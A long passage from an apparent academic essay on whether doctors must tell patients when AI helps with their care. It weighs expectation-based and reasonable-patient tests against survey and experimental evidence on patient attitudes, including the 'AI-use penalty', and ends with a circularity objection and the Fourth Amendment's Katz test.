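Clinicians have more practical objections. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online focus groups held in May and June 2025 with 19 people connected with the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including clinicians, developers and patient advocates. The patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted doctors to tell patients about AI. The physicians worried that this would overwhelm patients and add to their own work, and one provider expected to spend most of each appointment explaining AI tools. Only five of the 19 were health care providers, so the study is better evidence of what the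 objections are than of how many doctors share them. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, physicians interviewed about mental health care favoured openness, and one family doctor saw no reason to hide the tools from patients.

A bioinformatician in the Houston study asked whether surgeons would also need permission to use a particular type of suture, and what they should do if the patient asked for a different one. The same person asked whether a doctor on call should have to disclose looking something up in the middle of the night. The suture questions are about permission, which a duty to disclose does not require, and most patients have no expectations about sutures. Dana Hurley's complaint was about who had operated on her, and she could have made it without knowing anything about sutures. Most patients would probably be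 glad that the doctor on call had looked something up.

Another provider said that some models could not be turned off, and wondered whether a patient who objected to AI would have to go without care. This is a serious problem for a right to refuse AI, but a doctor can still tell patients about a system that cannot be turned off. Some participants proposed telling patients about AI without letting them opt out.

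The workload objection depends on how much doctors have to say. It is a fair criticism of Alberta's rule, which demands a fuller explanation. Telling a patient that software read the scan takes a few seconds, although some patients will have questions. Short disclosures may also be more popular. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* compared several ways of disclosing that AI had helped to write a message, and people preferred the shortest: "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools." But this version is short partly because it is vague, and a patient could take it to mean that Dr T. had used a spellchecker.

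Doctors could also avoid overload by disclosing fewer uses. Ulizio and colleagues suggest a scale based on how directly AI affects a decision or a message to the patient. Doctors would have to disclose AI that wrote a message or the notes of a visit, but not a risk calculator or a quick question to OpenEvidence, a program that summarises medical research. These examples don't fit the principle very well, since a risk score may determine whether a patient has surgery, while the notes only record what happened. Mello, Char and Xu instead use two factors, which the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises as the risk of physical harm and how far patients can act on what they are told.

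A duty to disclose only when a decision is delegated to AI would be simpler. Susannah Rose, whom Kusterbeck interviewed for a trade publication, thinks a tool that only gives clinicians useful information is much like the decision support they already have. If a tool makes decisions by itself, she thinks patients should be notified and asked for their consent. An expectation-based test could require disclosure in the same cases without requiring consent. Patients would be told about AI only when it had taken over part of the judgement they expected from a person.

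Accepting this limit would mean agreeing with Hatherley about most of the cases he writes about. Under both his view and the expectation-based test, a doctor who uses software for information and then reaches an independent conclusion does nothing wrong by not mentioning it. The two views differ when a doctor nominally uses the software as decision support but accepts whatever it recommends. Hatherley would say that the doctor is misusing the software and should stop. That is a good answer if the software was meant only to inform the doctor, but the patient has still been misled in the meantime.

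This answer doesn't work for software designed to decide by itself. Hatherley's article doesn't cover such systems, and he accepted on the podcast that automating the whole process of treatment and decision-making might be different. The FDA considered IDx-DR safe enough to allow onto the market, so there is nothing to fix or withdraw, but a patient may still assume that a person examined the images of their eyes. According to Hatherley's thesis, the manufacturer advises clinicians to tell patients "that their images are analyzed" to see whether they need an eye specialist. The advice, as he quotes it, doesn't mention that a computer analyses them.

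## What patients expect and what they want to be told

The expectation-based test protects patients who believe that a human is doing the work. Researchers have seldom asked patients whether they believe this, and have more often asked whether doctors should tell patients about AI.

A man who thinks software probably read his X-ray may still say that the clinic should have told him. His neighbour, who assumes a radiologist read hers, may say that she doesn't need to be told about AI. If software alone read both X-rays, the predictive version of the test requires disclosure only to the neighbour.

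Someone who says that doctors should disclose AI has a normative expectation of being told about it, but the normative version of the test requires an expectation that a human will do the work. A patient can think that doctors should disclose AI and still be happy for them to use it. If wanting to be told were enough, doctors would have to disclose whatever most people wanted to hear about, and beliefs about who decides would no longer matter.

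### What people believe is happening

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had "ever used artificial intelligence (AI) as part of your healthcare". Only 16% said yes, while 37% said no and 46% chose "not sure", which was one of the answers offered.

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, break these answers down by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% said yes, compared with 11% of those with a high school education or less. But the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure (48% and 46%). Only 22% of the people who said yes thought they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used AI.

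*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a Belgian study, asked patients whether AI had played a part in diagnosing their cancer. Of the 51 who answered, four said yes, 35 said no and 12 were unsure. These answers were firmer than in the American survey, with nearly twice the share saying no, perhaps because one recent diagnosis is easier to judge than a lifetime of health care. But this was a small group from one hospital, and the two countries may differ.

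Nobody checked either set of answers against medical records, so neither study shows how many patients were mistaken. Most of the 37% of Americans who said no may have been right.

Some patients probably expect a human because no alternative has occurred to them. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports on 313 patients of a safety-net health system, which treats people whether or not they can pay. Although 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. The response rate was 5%, and people who answer a survey about AI may well know more about it than people who don't.

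### Comparing patients with doctors

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. For several reasons, the gap between this figure and the 16% of patients who say a provider has used AI does not mean that 65% of patients have received care involving AI without knowing it.

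The 81% figure overstates how many physicians reported using AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the share reporting "any awareness or use" of AI. The association gave physicians a list of 17 uses and asked which ones they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. The association reached 81% by adding another 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The answers were self-reported, and nobody verified which tools the practices had.

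Many of the uses would also mean little to a patient. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians reported. Between 28% and 30% used AI for each of three kinds of paperwork: discharge instructions and care plans, billing codes and visit notes, and chart summaries. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. A doctor who asks an AI program about new blood pressure guidelines counts as a user, even without entering any patient's details. In *Disclosure Without Control*, a physician's commentary on the two surveys, Ashoo (2026) points out that doctors can count as AI users without doing anything a patient would notice or consider personal.

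The surveys also differ in that the association counted doctors who use AI, while patients were asked whether any provider had ever used it. A doctor who uses AI on one patient a month counts the same in the association's figure as a radiologist who uses it on every scan, though the radiologist uses it on far more patients. Most people see many doctors over the years. The true share of patients whose providers have used AI could therefore be higher than the share of doctors who use it. Hospitals also run software that no individual doctor chose. Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024.

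So the true gap could be larger or smaller than 65 points. Ashoo concludes more cautiously that AI use is significant in American medicine and that very few patients know about it. That seems right, but patients who don't know AI was used don't necessarily believe that a human did the work.

### What people say doctors should tell them

People are much more certain about what they want. In the June 2026 survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them about using AI in their care, and 7% said it was not too important or not at all important. The Pew Research Center also asked half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider or the provider's office should tell them when AI does each of six tasks.

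| Task | Should tell me | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Supporters of either the expectation-based test or the reasonable-patient test would predict this order, since the tasks closest to a doctor's judgement come first. They would find it harder to explain why a majority wants to be told about AI in scheduling. A patient may expect a receptionist to book her appointment, but booking is not part of the judgement she came for, and she would be unlikely to refuse treatment because software chose the time. A law that simply followed these majorities would look like Alberta's, which requires doctors to disclose even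 an AI scribe.

Many people also want more than disclosure. Yam and colleagues report that 63% would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% are comfortable with the say they have. An expectation-based test would not give the 63% more say, because it lets the doctor use AI after telling them.

An earlier survey also found strong support for disclosure. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 2,021 US adults in the summer of 2023. They gave participants a statement about AI in their own care, "It is important that I am notified", and asked how true it was. The options ran from "not at all true", which scored 1, to "very true", which scored 4. "Very true" was the answer of 62.7%, and only 4.8% chose "not at all true". (This appears to be the 63% that Mello, Char and Xu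 rely on.)

The average score was 3.39. A previous study used the same scale to ask about notification when others use a patient's health information or biospecimens, such as blood and tissue samples, and the averages were 3.15 and 3.13, respectively. This comparison is more informative than the 62.7% alone, because all three scores should have been about the same if people merely liked being notified. However, the studies took place at different times with different participants, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

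Older people cared more about being notified than younger ones, averaging 3.57 among those aged 60 or over and 3.14 among those under 30. Women averaged 3.45 and men 3.32. People with at least some college education averaged about 3.5, compared with 3.14 for those who had not finished high school. White respondents averaged 3.46, Hispanic respondents 3.28 and Black respondents 3.21. All of these averages lie between "fairly true" and "very true", so every group wanted notification on average, though some wanted it more strongly.

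The 2026 survey found a similar racial difference. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to hear about AI that analyses scans, makes diagnoses or explains lab results. Yam and colleagues report that 60% of White adults thought they had little or no say over AI in their care, compared with 43% of Black adults and 40% of Hispanic adults. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if people valued notification less when they felt powerless to act on it.

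The difference between 62.7% in 2023 and 72% in 2026 does not show that attitudes changed, because the questions and answer scales were different. Platt and colleagues had also shown participants a video about how AI is used in health care.

### The doctor's tool

Interviews and focus groups give a better idea of why patients do or don't want to know. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gundlack, Negash and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 35 German patients. One, aged 74, described AI as a tool for the doctor, like a scalpel. The Belgian patient who compared his doctor to a plumber said much the same: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." A British patient in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted to hear whether the heart scan was good or bad, and was "not really worried about how that outcome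 was achieved".

These patients do have an expectation that AI could violate, because calling AI the doctor's tool implies that the doctor is using it. Other participants were more explicit. A second British patient imagined the consultant checking the AI's report against the patient's notes to see whether it was reasonable. A Belgian patient insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it". A 29-year-old in Germany worried that a doctor might rely on the program so much that he would sign off its answer without checking.

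If this is what patients mean by a tool, they expect the doctor to make the decision. Delegating it to software would violate that expectation, but using software for decision support would not. A patient could, without contradiction, say that the doctor needn't mention the software and still be angry to learn that the doctor had only passed on its answer. This supports a duty to disclose AI involvement only when the doctor delegates the decision.

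The researchers may have encouraged this view, however. The Belgian interviewers began by describing a future tool that would act alongside physicians. The British patients had joined a trial of the software and knew that a cardiologist would make the diagnosis. It is less clear what patients assume when nobody has described the arrangement to them.

Other patients wanted to know when AI was involved. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, another focus group study, one participant wanted doctors to tell patients whenever AI had made a finding. Another wanted to know before seeing the doctor, to have time to think about it. A Belgian patient thought people should be able to decide about a procedure based on whether AI was involved, which is a claim about materiality rather than expectations.

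These studies are too small to show how common each view is, but they show that patients who say they want to be told can mean quite different things by it.

### What a survey answer is worth

None of these surveys asked people whether they would still want to hear about AI if it meant a shorter discussion of their treatment or a notice at every appointment. The physicians whom Ulizio and colleagues interviewed worried about drawbacks like these. Physicians in the Belgian study were also concerned that software designed to miss as few cancers as possible will mark many harmless spots, and that patients who hear about them may worry or have unnecessary tests.

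Answers also depend on how the options are worded. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 patients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan in Alabama. They asked whether medical centres should inform patients about AI that enhances their care, and 89% chose "Yes, patients deserve to know". The word "deserve" makes it awkward to say no, but this may not have mattered much, because 90% also agreed with a plainer statement that they should be informed if AI was applied to their images.

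In the same survey, 91% of patients said that a doctor who disagreed with the AI should explain the disagreement in the report. But when asked how such a doctor should proceed with their care, half chose an answer in which the doctor would not tell them the AI's result. The other half chose "other", which was the only alternative. Roughly four in ten patients must therefore have asked for an explanation and then, two questions later, accepted not getting one. Many people's wish to be told seems sincere but not very firm.

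It is also unclear what people take "AI" to mean when they answer questions about it. Ashoo's examples of what the term could cover include a general question to a search tool, a scribe, a prediction that a patient will deteriorate, and a program that decides which scans a radiologist reads first. A patient whose electrocardiogram came with an automatic reading could honestly answer yes or no to the question about AI in their care. Two-thirds of the patients in Alabama said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine. Platt and colleagues' video would have made the term clearer, but it also made the participants less typical, since ordinary patients don't watch a video before their appointments.

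People who are happy with an AI system may still want to know about it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a second report on the June 2026 survey, found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. But 81% said that a provider should tell them when AI makes a diagnosis. Even if the other 19% were all comfortable with AI, that would leave about 11% of adults who were comfortable with it and still wanted to be told. For these people at least, the point of disclosure is not to help them avoid AI.

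The same report comes closer than the others to measuring a normative expectation of human involvement. In it, 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, but only 26% were open to this without a final human review. Just 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone. In Alabama, 66% of patients said they would not accept a screening scan that only an algorithm had read. People clearly prefer a human to check the work, but that is different from believing they are owed a human check.

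### What "not sure" means for the test

The 46% who did not know whether a provider had used AI are a problem for the expectation-based test, because its first step requires an expectation about who or what decides, and they seem not to have one. If so, the 37% who said no are the only people the predictive version would clearly protect, although far more people want to be told. The European rule on chatbots does cover people who are unsure.

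But the survey question covered any use of AI by any provider, which is much broader than who reads a scan. A woman might answer "not sure" because her doctor could have used AI to write up a visit, yet still assume that a radiologist looked at her mammogram, which is the expectation the test requires. A man who answered "yes" because his doctor uses an AI scribe might be just as certain that a human read his scan. The share of patients who expect a human reader could therefore be much higher than 37%.

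A reasonable-person test would not remove the difficulty. If nearly half of adults really had no idea who reads their scans, a court would struggle to say that a reasonable person firmly expects a radiologist to do it. The normative version of the test works better here, because a patient who is unsure whether a doctor read the scan can still be sure that a doctor should have.

A more useful survey would ask people who they think read their most recent scan, how confident they are, and whether they would feel deceived to learn that software had read it alone. If most people confidently named a doctor and said they would feel deceived, there would be much stronger evidence for the argument that a doctor's silence misleads patients. If most said they had never thought about it and didn't mind, that argument would apply mainly to patients who had given their doctor some sign of what they believed.

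## Whether disclosure changes patients' choices, and what that would prove

Most Americans say that doctors should tell them about AI, but the reasonable-patient test depends on what patients would do with the information. Researchers have studied this by describing invented doctors and appointments, mentioning AI in some versions, and comparing how people rate the doctor, whether they would book an appointment and whether they would follow the doctor's advice. Consent to a particular treatment is the most important measure for materiality.

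### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 US adults three adverts each for fictitious family doctors. Some people saw only adverts saying that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and the others saw only adverts saying that it never did.

People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Participants were less willing to book an appointment with these doctors, recommend them or follow their treatment plans, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. They would also pay less, wait fewer days and travel less far to see them. Reis and colleagues call this pattern an AI-use penalty, meaning that people rate a professional lower if they hear that the professional uses AI.

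After allowing for the doctor's age and gender, the statement about AI accounted for about 4% of the variation in warmth ratings, 5% in competence ratings, and 7% in both willingness to book and willingness to follow the treatment plan. A figure of 7% means the two groups differed by roughly half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The effect on what people would pay was much smaller, at 1%.

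The researchers chose "never uses AI" as the comparison so that people wouldn't have to guess whether a doctor who didn't mention AI used it. But under a duty to disclose, patients would be told about AI use when they would otherwise hear nothing, and few doctors who say nothing about AI would be willing to promise never to use it. Such a promise might also attract people who dislike AI, in which case part of the gap reflects the appeal of doctors who avoid it.

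In an earlier experiment, reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults adverts that either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Average willingness to book, on a five-point scale, was 3.61 with no mention of AI, 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for AI in treatment. Mentioning AI in diagnosis or treatment therefore lowered willingness by about 0.4 standard deviations. Competence ratings fell less, from 3.85 to 3.66 for diagnostic AI. These results show that the penalty occurs even when the comparison doctor doesn't promise to avoid AI.

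An advert that mentions a doctor's use of AI gives people little else to judge the doctor by. Participants in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said they would not think differently of their own doctor for using AI, and some had known their doctors for years. One said their opinion might improve, because using AI would show that the doctor was keeping up with new research. Disclosure may well matter more to someone choosing a stranger than to someone who already trusts their doctor.

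### Whether the doctor judges first

The adverts did not explain how the doctors used AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied this in two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants whose average age was about 25. Each participant imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including a routine screening and an emergency.

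In the first experiment, the doctor used either no AI, software that highlighted features in retinal images, or software that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice hardly changed, at 5.55, 5.62 and 5.42, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

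The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the software's output together with the images or after reaching an independent assessment.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
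| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was lower than without AI only when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis before reaching a conclusion. Highlighting raised trust. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and one wanted doctors to give their own diagnosis first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

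Patients in several focus groups saw AI as the doctor's tool, and these results fit that view. People seem to mind AI when it might replace the doctor's judgement, and to like it when it gives the doctor more information. This somewhat supports requiring disclosure only when a doctor delegates a decision to AI.

The second experiment found some differences in willingness to follow the advice, but even the lowest score was not significantly below the score without AI. This doesn't show that disclosure has no effect on what patients do. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that all four consultations ended with a worrying result that called for action, so people may have followed the advice to be on the safe side. Someone who learned that software had found nothing wrong, like the patient in Rodriguez's MRI story, might react more strongly.

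### Choosing between visits that all involve AI

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth photographs it and AI makes an initial diagnosis. Participants repeatedly chose between two versions of the visit. The study used a conjoint design, varying several features of the visit at once to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

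People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. The AI's performance had a larger effect. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, people were 19 points more likely to choose AI that was about as good as one, 25 points more likely to choose AI as good as a specialist, and 32 points more likely to choose AI better than a specialist. Approval by the FDA and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US medical centre, each added 11 points, and certification by a local hospital added 8.

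Participants had to choose among visits that all involved AI, so the study can't show how many people would refuse AI altogether. It also doesn't rule out aversion to AI, because someone who dislikes all AI would still pick the most accurate system if forced to choose. But it shows that a doctor who says only "we use AI" leaves out how well the AI works, which is what patients most want to know. The AI-use penalty may partly be a reaction to not knowing this.

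### Messages with an AI label

The experiment in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* separated the effect of AI writing a reply from the effect of saying that AI wrote it. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina read replies written by either doctors or AI. The replies were to invented patients who had asked about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Each reply was labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled, and some labels were false.

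People rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. But labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and 0.09 compared with no label, regardless of who had written it. The effect was about the same whether the reply concerned a possible cancer or a prescription refill. Most people were still satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written (78%, compared with 81% for replies without a label).

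This experiment measured satisfaction with a message rather than a decision about care, so it provides little evidence about materiality. It is more useful to supporters of the expectation-based test, because people reacted almost identically to a human label and to no label. The researchers suggest that people may assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. But they didn't ask participants what they had assumed, and the assumption may be weaker now than in 2023.

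### From ratings to consent

None of these experiments measured consent to a treatment directly, and no published study appears to have offered people the same treatment with and without disclosing the use of AI and counted how many refused. The nearest evidence is mixed. AI made a clear difference when Reis and colleagues asked whether people would follow the treatment plan of a doctor in an advert. It made much less difference when Schaffernak and colleagues described an illness and the doctor's advice, which is closer to real consent.

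Average ratings can't show how many patients would choose differently. When the adverts in the 2025 experiment mentioned diagnostic AI, average willingness to book fell by 0.45 points. Everybody could have become slightly less keen, in which case perhaps nobody would have gone to a different doctor. Or about one person in nine could have dropped from 5 to 1 while the rest didn't change their minds. A court would want to know which of these had happened.

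The missing experiment would not be hard to design, because researchers have already done something similar with conflicts of interest. In *An empirical method for materiality*, Spece, Yokum and colleagues (2014) asked 691 people to imagine that a cardiologist had recommended a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Those told that the cardiologist part-owned the hospital where the procedure would take place were significantly less likely to accept it. Researchers could run the same experiment but disclose the use of AI instead of the cardiologist's ownership.

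People who say they would avoid a doctor may still turn up when the decision is real. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Patients who were told this in their appointment reminder knew more about their doctors' finances afterwards, but they did not miss or cancel more appointments than the other patients, and they trusted their doctors as much. Keeping an appointment is a smaller decision than accepting a stent, so this result is compatible with the one about stents.

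Some evidence suggests that people avoid AI when they can have a human instead. According to *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, Longoni and Bonezzi found that 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for one by a human provider. But their study compared AI with a human, whereas most disclosures would be about a human who uses AI.

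### How many changed minds are enough?

Suppose somebody ran the missing experiment. In this invented example, 90% of people consent to an operation when nobody mentions AI, and 78% consent when the doctor says AI helped recommend it.

The gap of 12 points is only the minimum for M, Findley and co-authors' measure of how many patients would change their decision. Out of 100 patients, 10 would refuse the operation if nobody mentioned AI. If the disclosure persuaded *x* of those 10 to accept, then 12 + *x* of the other 90 must have refused, so that the total still fell to 78. The number who changed their minds is therefore:

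M = 12 + 2*x*, where *x* is between 0 and 10

M could be anything from 12% to 32%. There would also be sampling error, so with 100 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be between 2 and 22 points, although a larger experiment would narrow this range.

Findley and co-authors, as Hatherley describes their view, think information is likely to be material if it would change the decisions of a substantial number of patients. Even an exact figure would not settle whether the AI was material without a threshold for "substantial". If the threshold is 10%, the AI was material. If it is 25%, the experiment is inconclusive, and if it is 50%, the AI was not material.

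High and low thresholds are both defensible. A doctor could point out that 78% of patients would accept the operation anyway, so the typical patient doesn't mind the AI. But a hospital that performed 1,000 of these operations a year without mentioning AI would operate on at least 120 people who would have refused if they had known.

The law offers little help in choosing a threshold. *The importance of being important* (Matthews, Flugge and Phillips, 2026) describes a similar problem in US consumer deception lawsuits, where plaintiffs must often prove that a false statement was material but there is little legal authority on how to prove it. Researchers could test the effect of disclosing AI involvement alongside the effect of disclosing facts whose status is clearer. If mentioning AI changed as many decisions as mentioning a risk that doctors already have to disclose, it would be hard to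 call AI involvement immaterial.

The expectation-based test doesn't need a threshold of this kind, because it doesn't depend on how many patients would change their decision.

### Prejudiced and unstable preferences

Hatherley argues that no experiment of this kind could establish a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay. M would be high, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He adds that preferences are often unstable, so what patients would do today is a poor guide to what doctors ought to disclose.

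The example shows that a high M is not enough to create a duty. Supporters of the reasonable-patient test can reply that the fact must also bear on the patient's care. Software can affect whether a doctor finds a patient's cancer, but the doctor's sexuality does not. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of the medical literature, suggests asking whether AI's output changes the recommendation or introduces uncertain risk, and whether it would matter to a reasonable patient. By these criteria, doctors would have to disclose their use of many diagnostic programs but not their sexuality.

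Some of the evidence makes this reply harder to defend. People who saw the 2025 adverts rated doctors as less competent even for using AI in administration, and these ratings did not differ significantly from those for diagnostic AI. Perhaps people were worried about privacy, or assumed that a doctor who used AI for paperwork would also use it for diagnosis. But they may have been reacting only to the word "AI", in which case some of the reaction to diagnostic AI may also have little to do with patients' care.

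The objection that patients' preferences about AI are unstable is weaker. Patients' feelings about surgery or a drug's side effects can change too, and doctors still have to tell them about the risks. If preferences about AI change, researchers can measure them again and a hospital might have to revise its policy, but a patient's current concern is still relevant to the decision they are making.

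### Aversion to doctors who use software

Findley and co-authors relied partly on algorithm aversion to argue that patients would change their decisions. Hatherley also objected in 2024 that researchers had observed this aversion in people who use algorithms themselves, and that there was no evidence of a similar aversion to other people who use them, such as doctors.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. Karnopp, Morrison and Shaffer (2008), in *Diagnostic aids and overall physician ratings*, report that doctors who used a computer aid received lower ratings for diagnostic ability, professionalism and overall satisfaction. They add that the lower ratings appeared to result from the use of a computer rather than from the doctor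 needing help.

Shaffer, Probst and colleagues investigated the reasons in three more studies, reported in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (2013). According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), people rated doctors who decided alone or consulted colleagues more highly on several qualities than doctors who used software. But people were less likely to blame a doctor who had used software when things went wrong.

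The two advert experiments used much larger samples of the general public and show that the penalty extends to booking. It is therefore no longer plausible that people object only to algorithms and not to the doctors who use them. However, Hatherley's objection still stands, because nobody has shown that patients would change their *consent* decisions.

The penalty is also far from universal. The Germans trusted doctors more when software highlighted features for them. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) described to 730 British participants a family doctor who consults a computer program about a patient's stomach pain. The program recommends a test to rule out a serious disease. Participants' satisfaction was 14 to 20 points higher out of 100, depending on the test, when the doctor followed this advice. Only 6% thought doctors should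 never use such programs.

This doesn't prove that the British participants liked the software, because a doctor who ignored it also skipped a test for a serious disease. People may just want to be tested when they are ill. The participants were even more satisfied when the software suggested an invasive test than a noninvasive one.

### What a reasonable patient would do

Hatherley's last objection would apply even if many patients did refuse. He calls algorithm aversion an irrational bias and argues that a *reasonable* patient would be unlikely to have it. If so, the use of AI would not be material under a reasonable-patient standard.

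But refusing an algorithm's advice is irrational only if the patient has good reason to think it is at least as accurate as a human's. The adverts didn't say how accurate the AI was. Hatherley accepts that AI systems often perform worse in a new hospital than in development, so a patient who hears only that a doctor uses AI has some reason to hesitate. Similarly, someone who wanted to know more before taking an unnamed new drug would not seem biased against drugs.

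Patients can also worry about how software affects doctors. One German participant imagined that a stressed or irritable doctor might pass on the AI's recommendation, even if it was wrong, just to get through the work. This concern is reasonable even when the program is accurate, since any program makes some mistakes and a doctor who stops checking won't catch them. The timing experiment suggests that such concerns explain much of the penalty for suggested diagnoses, because the penalty disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first. Someone who was simply prejudiced against algorithms would presumably dislike the software whether the doctor looked at it first or last.

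A third reason for caution is that software may miss what is unusual about a patient. The Germans thought doctors who saw a suggested diagnosis along with the images were less likely to consider a patient's individual circumstances. Whether this concern is fair depends on the system and the doctor. A program that analyses only retinal images can't consider anything the patient said during the appointment, though a careful doctor can.

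Hatherley's objection is strongest when a patient knows that the doctor makes fewer mistakes with the software and checks its output, but still refuses because a computer was involved. A court could reasonably decide that such a refusal doesn't make the software material. But few patients know any of this about the software their doctors use.

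## What happens to the duty once AI is routine

Few patients know much about the software their doctors use, but more of them will come to expect it as it spreads. Under an expectation-based test, this could leave them with less protection than they have now. The argument, known as the circularity objection, goes as follows:

1. Doctors must disclose AI involvement only where patients reasonably expect a human to do the work.
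2. Hospitals use AI for more of the work, and patients come to expect it.
3. Using AI then no longer departs from what patients expect.
4. The duty to disclose ends, although the software does the same work and makes the same mistakes as before.

Hospitals have the duty to disclose, but they also decide how widely they use AI, so they can end the duty, even without planning to. If every hospital in a country said nothing about its software for ten years while people gradually learned of it, silence that was wrong at the start would be permissible by the end.

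### A line in the intake form

Suppose a clinic has software read its scans, and no doctor looks at them. Of the 1,000 patients it scans each year, 620 expect a radiologist to read the scan and 380 expect software. Suppose also that courts consider it reasonable to expect a human reader until more than half of patients expect software, a threshold invented for this example. The clinic therefore has to tell its patients about the software.

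The clinic instead adds a line to page six of its intake form: "We may use artificial intelligence and other technologies in your care." Of the 620 patients who had expected a radiologist to read the scan, one in five, or 124, read the line and conclude that software will do it. Now 504 patients expect software and 496 expect a radiologist, so the clinic has passed the threshold and no longer has to disclose the AI's involvement.

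The 124 have little to complain about, because they learned from the form roughly what would happen. The other 496 hold the same mistaken belief as before, but a court would now call it unreasonable because of what other patients think. A real court would probably have no exact threshold, so patients would lose the protection gradually.

Standard forms make this worse because they can change a patient's legal position without changing what the patient believes. Spector-Bagdady and London call agreement to such forms "front-door consent", since patients must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. The forms also cover billing, data security and state-required disclosures, so a line about AI is easy to miss. If a court presumes that patients know what they have signed, that line would count both as telling them about the software and as evidence that they expected it, and the clinic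 could end its duty to disclose.

Courts don't always presume this. The Pennsylvania court sent Edward Grabowski's claims to trial even though he had signed a form that mentioned "Dr. Quigley, et al". But "et al" is more obscure than a plain sentence about AI, so a clinic would have a better argument that its patients could have understood the sentence if they had read it.

### The same problem in US privacy law

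American courts have used a similar test for decades to decide whether the police have carried out a search. This matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a search without a warrant is usually unreasonable. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the device never entered the booth.

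Later courts adopted the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*. The person must have an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. These two requirements closely match the first two steps of the expectation-based test for AI.

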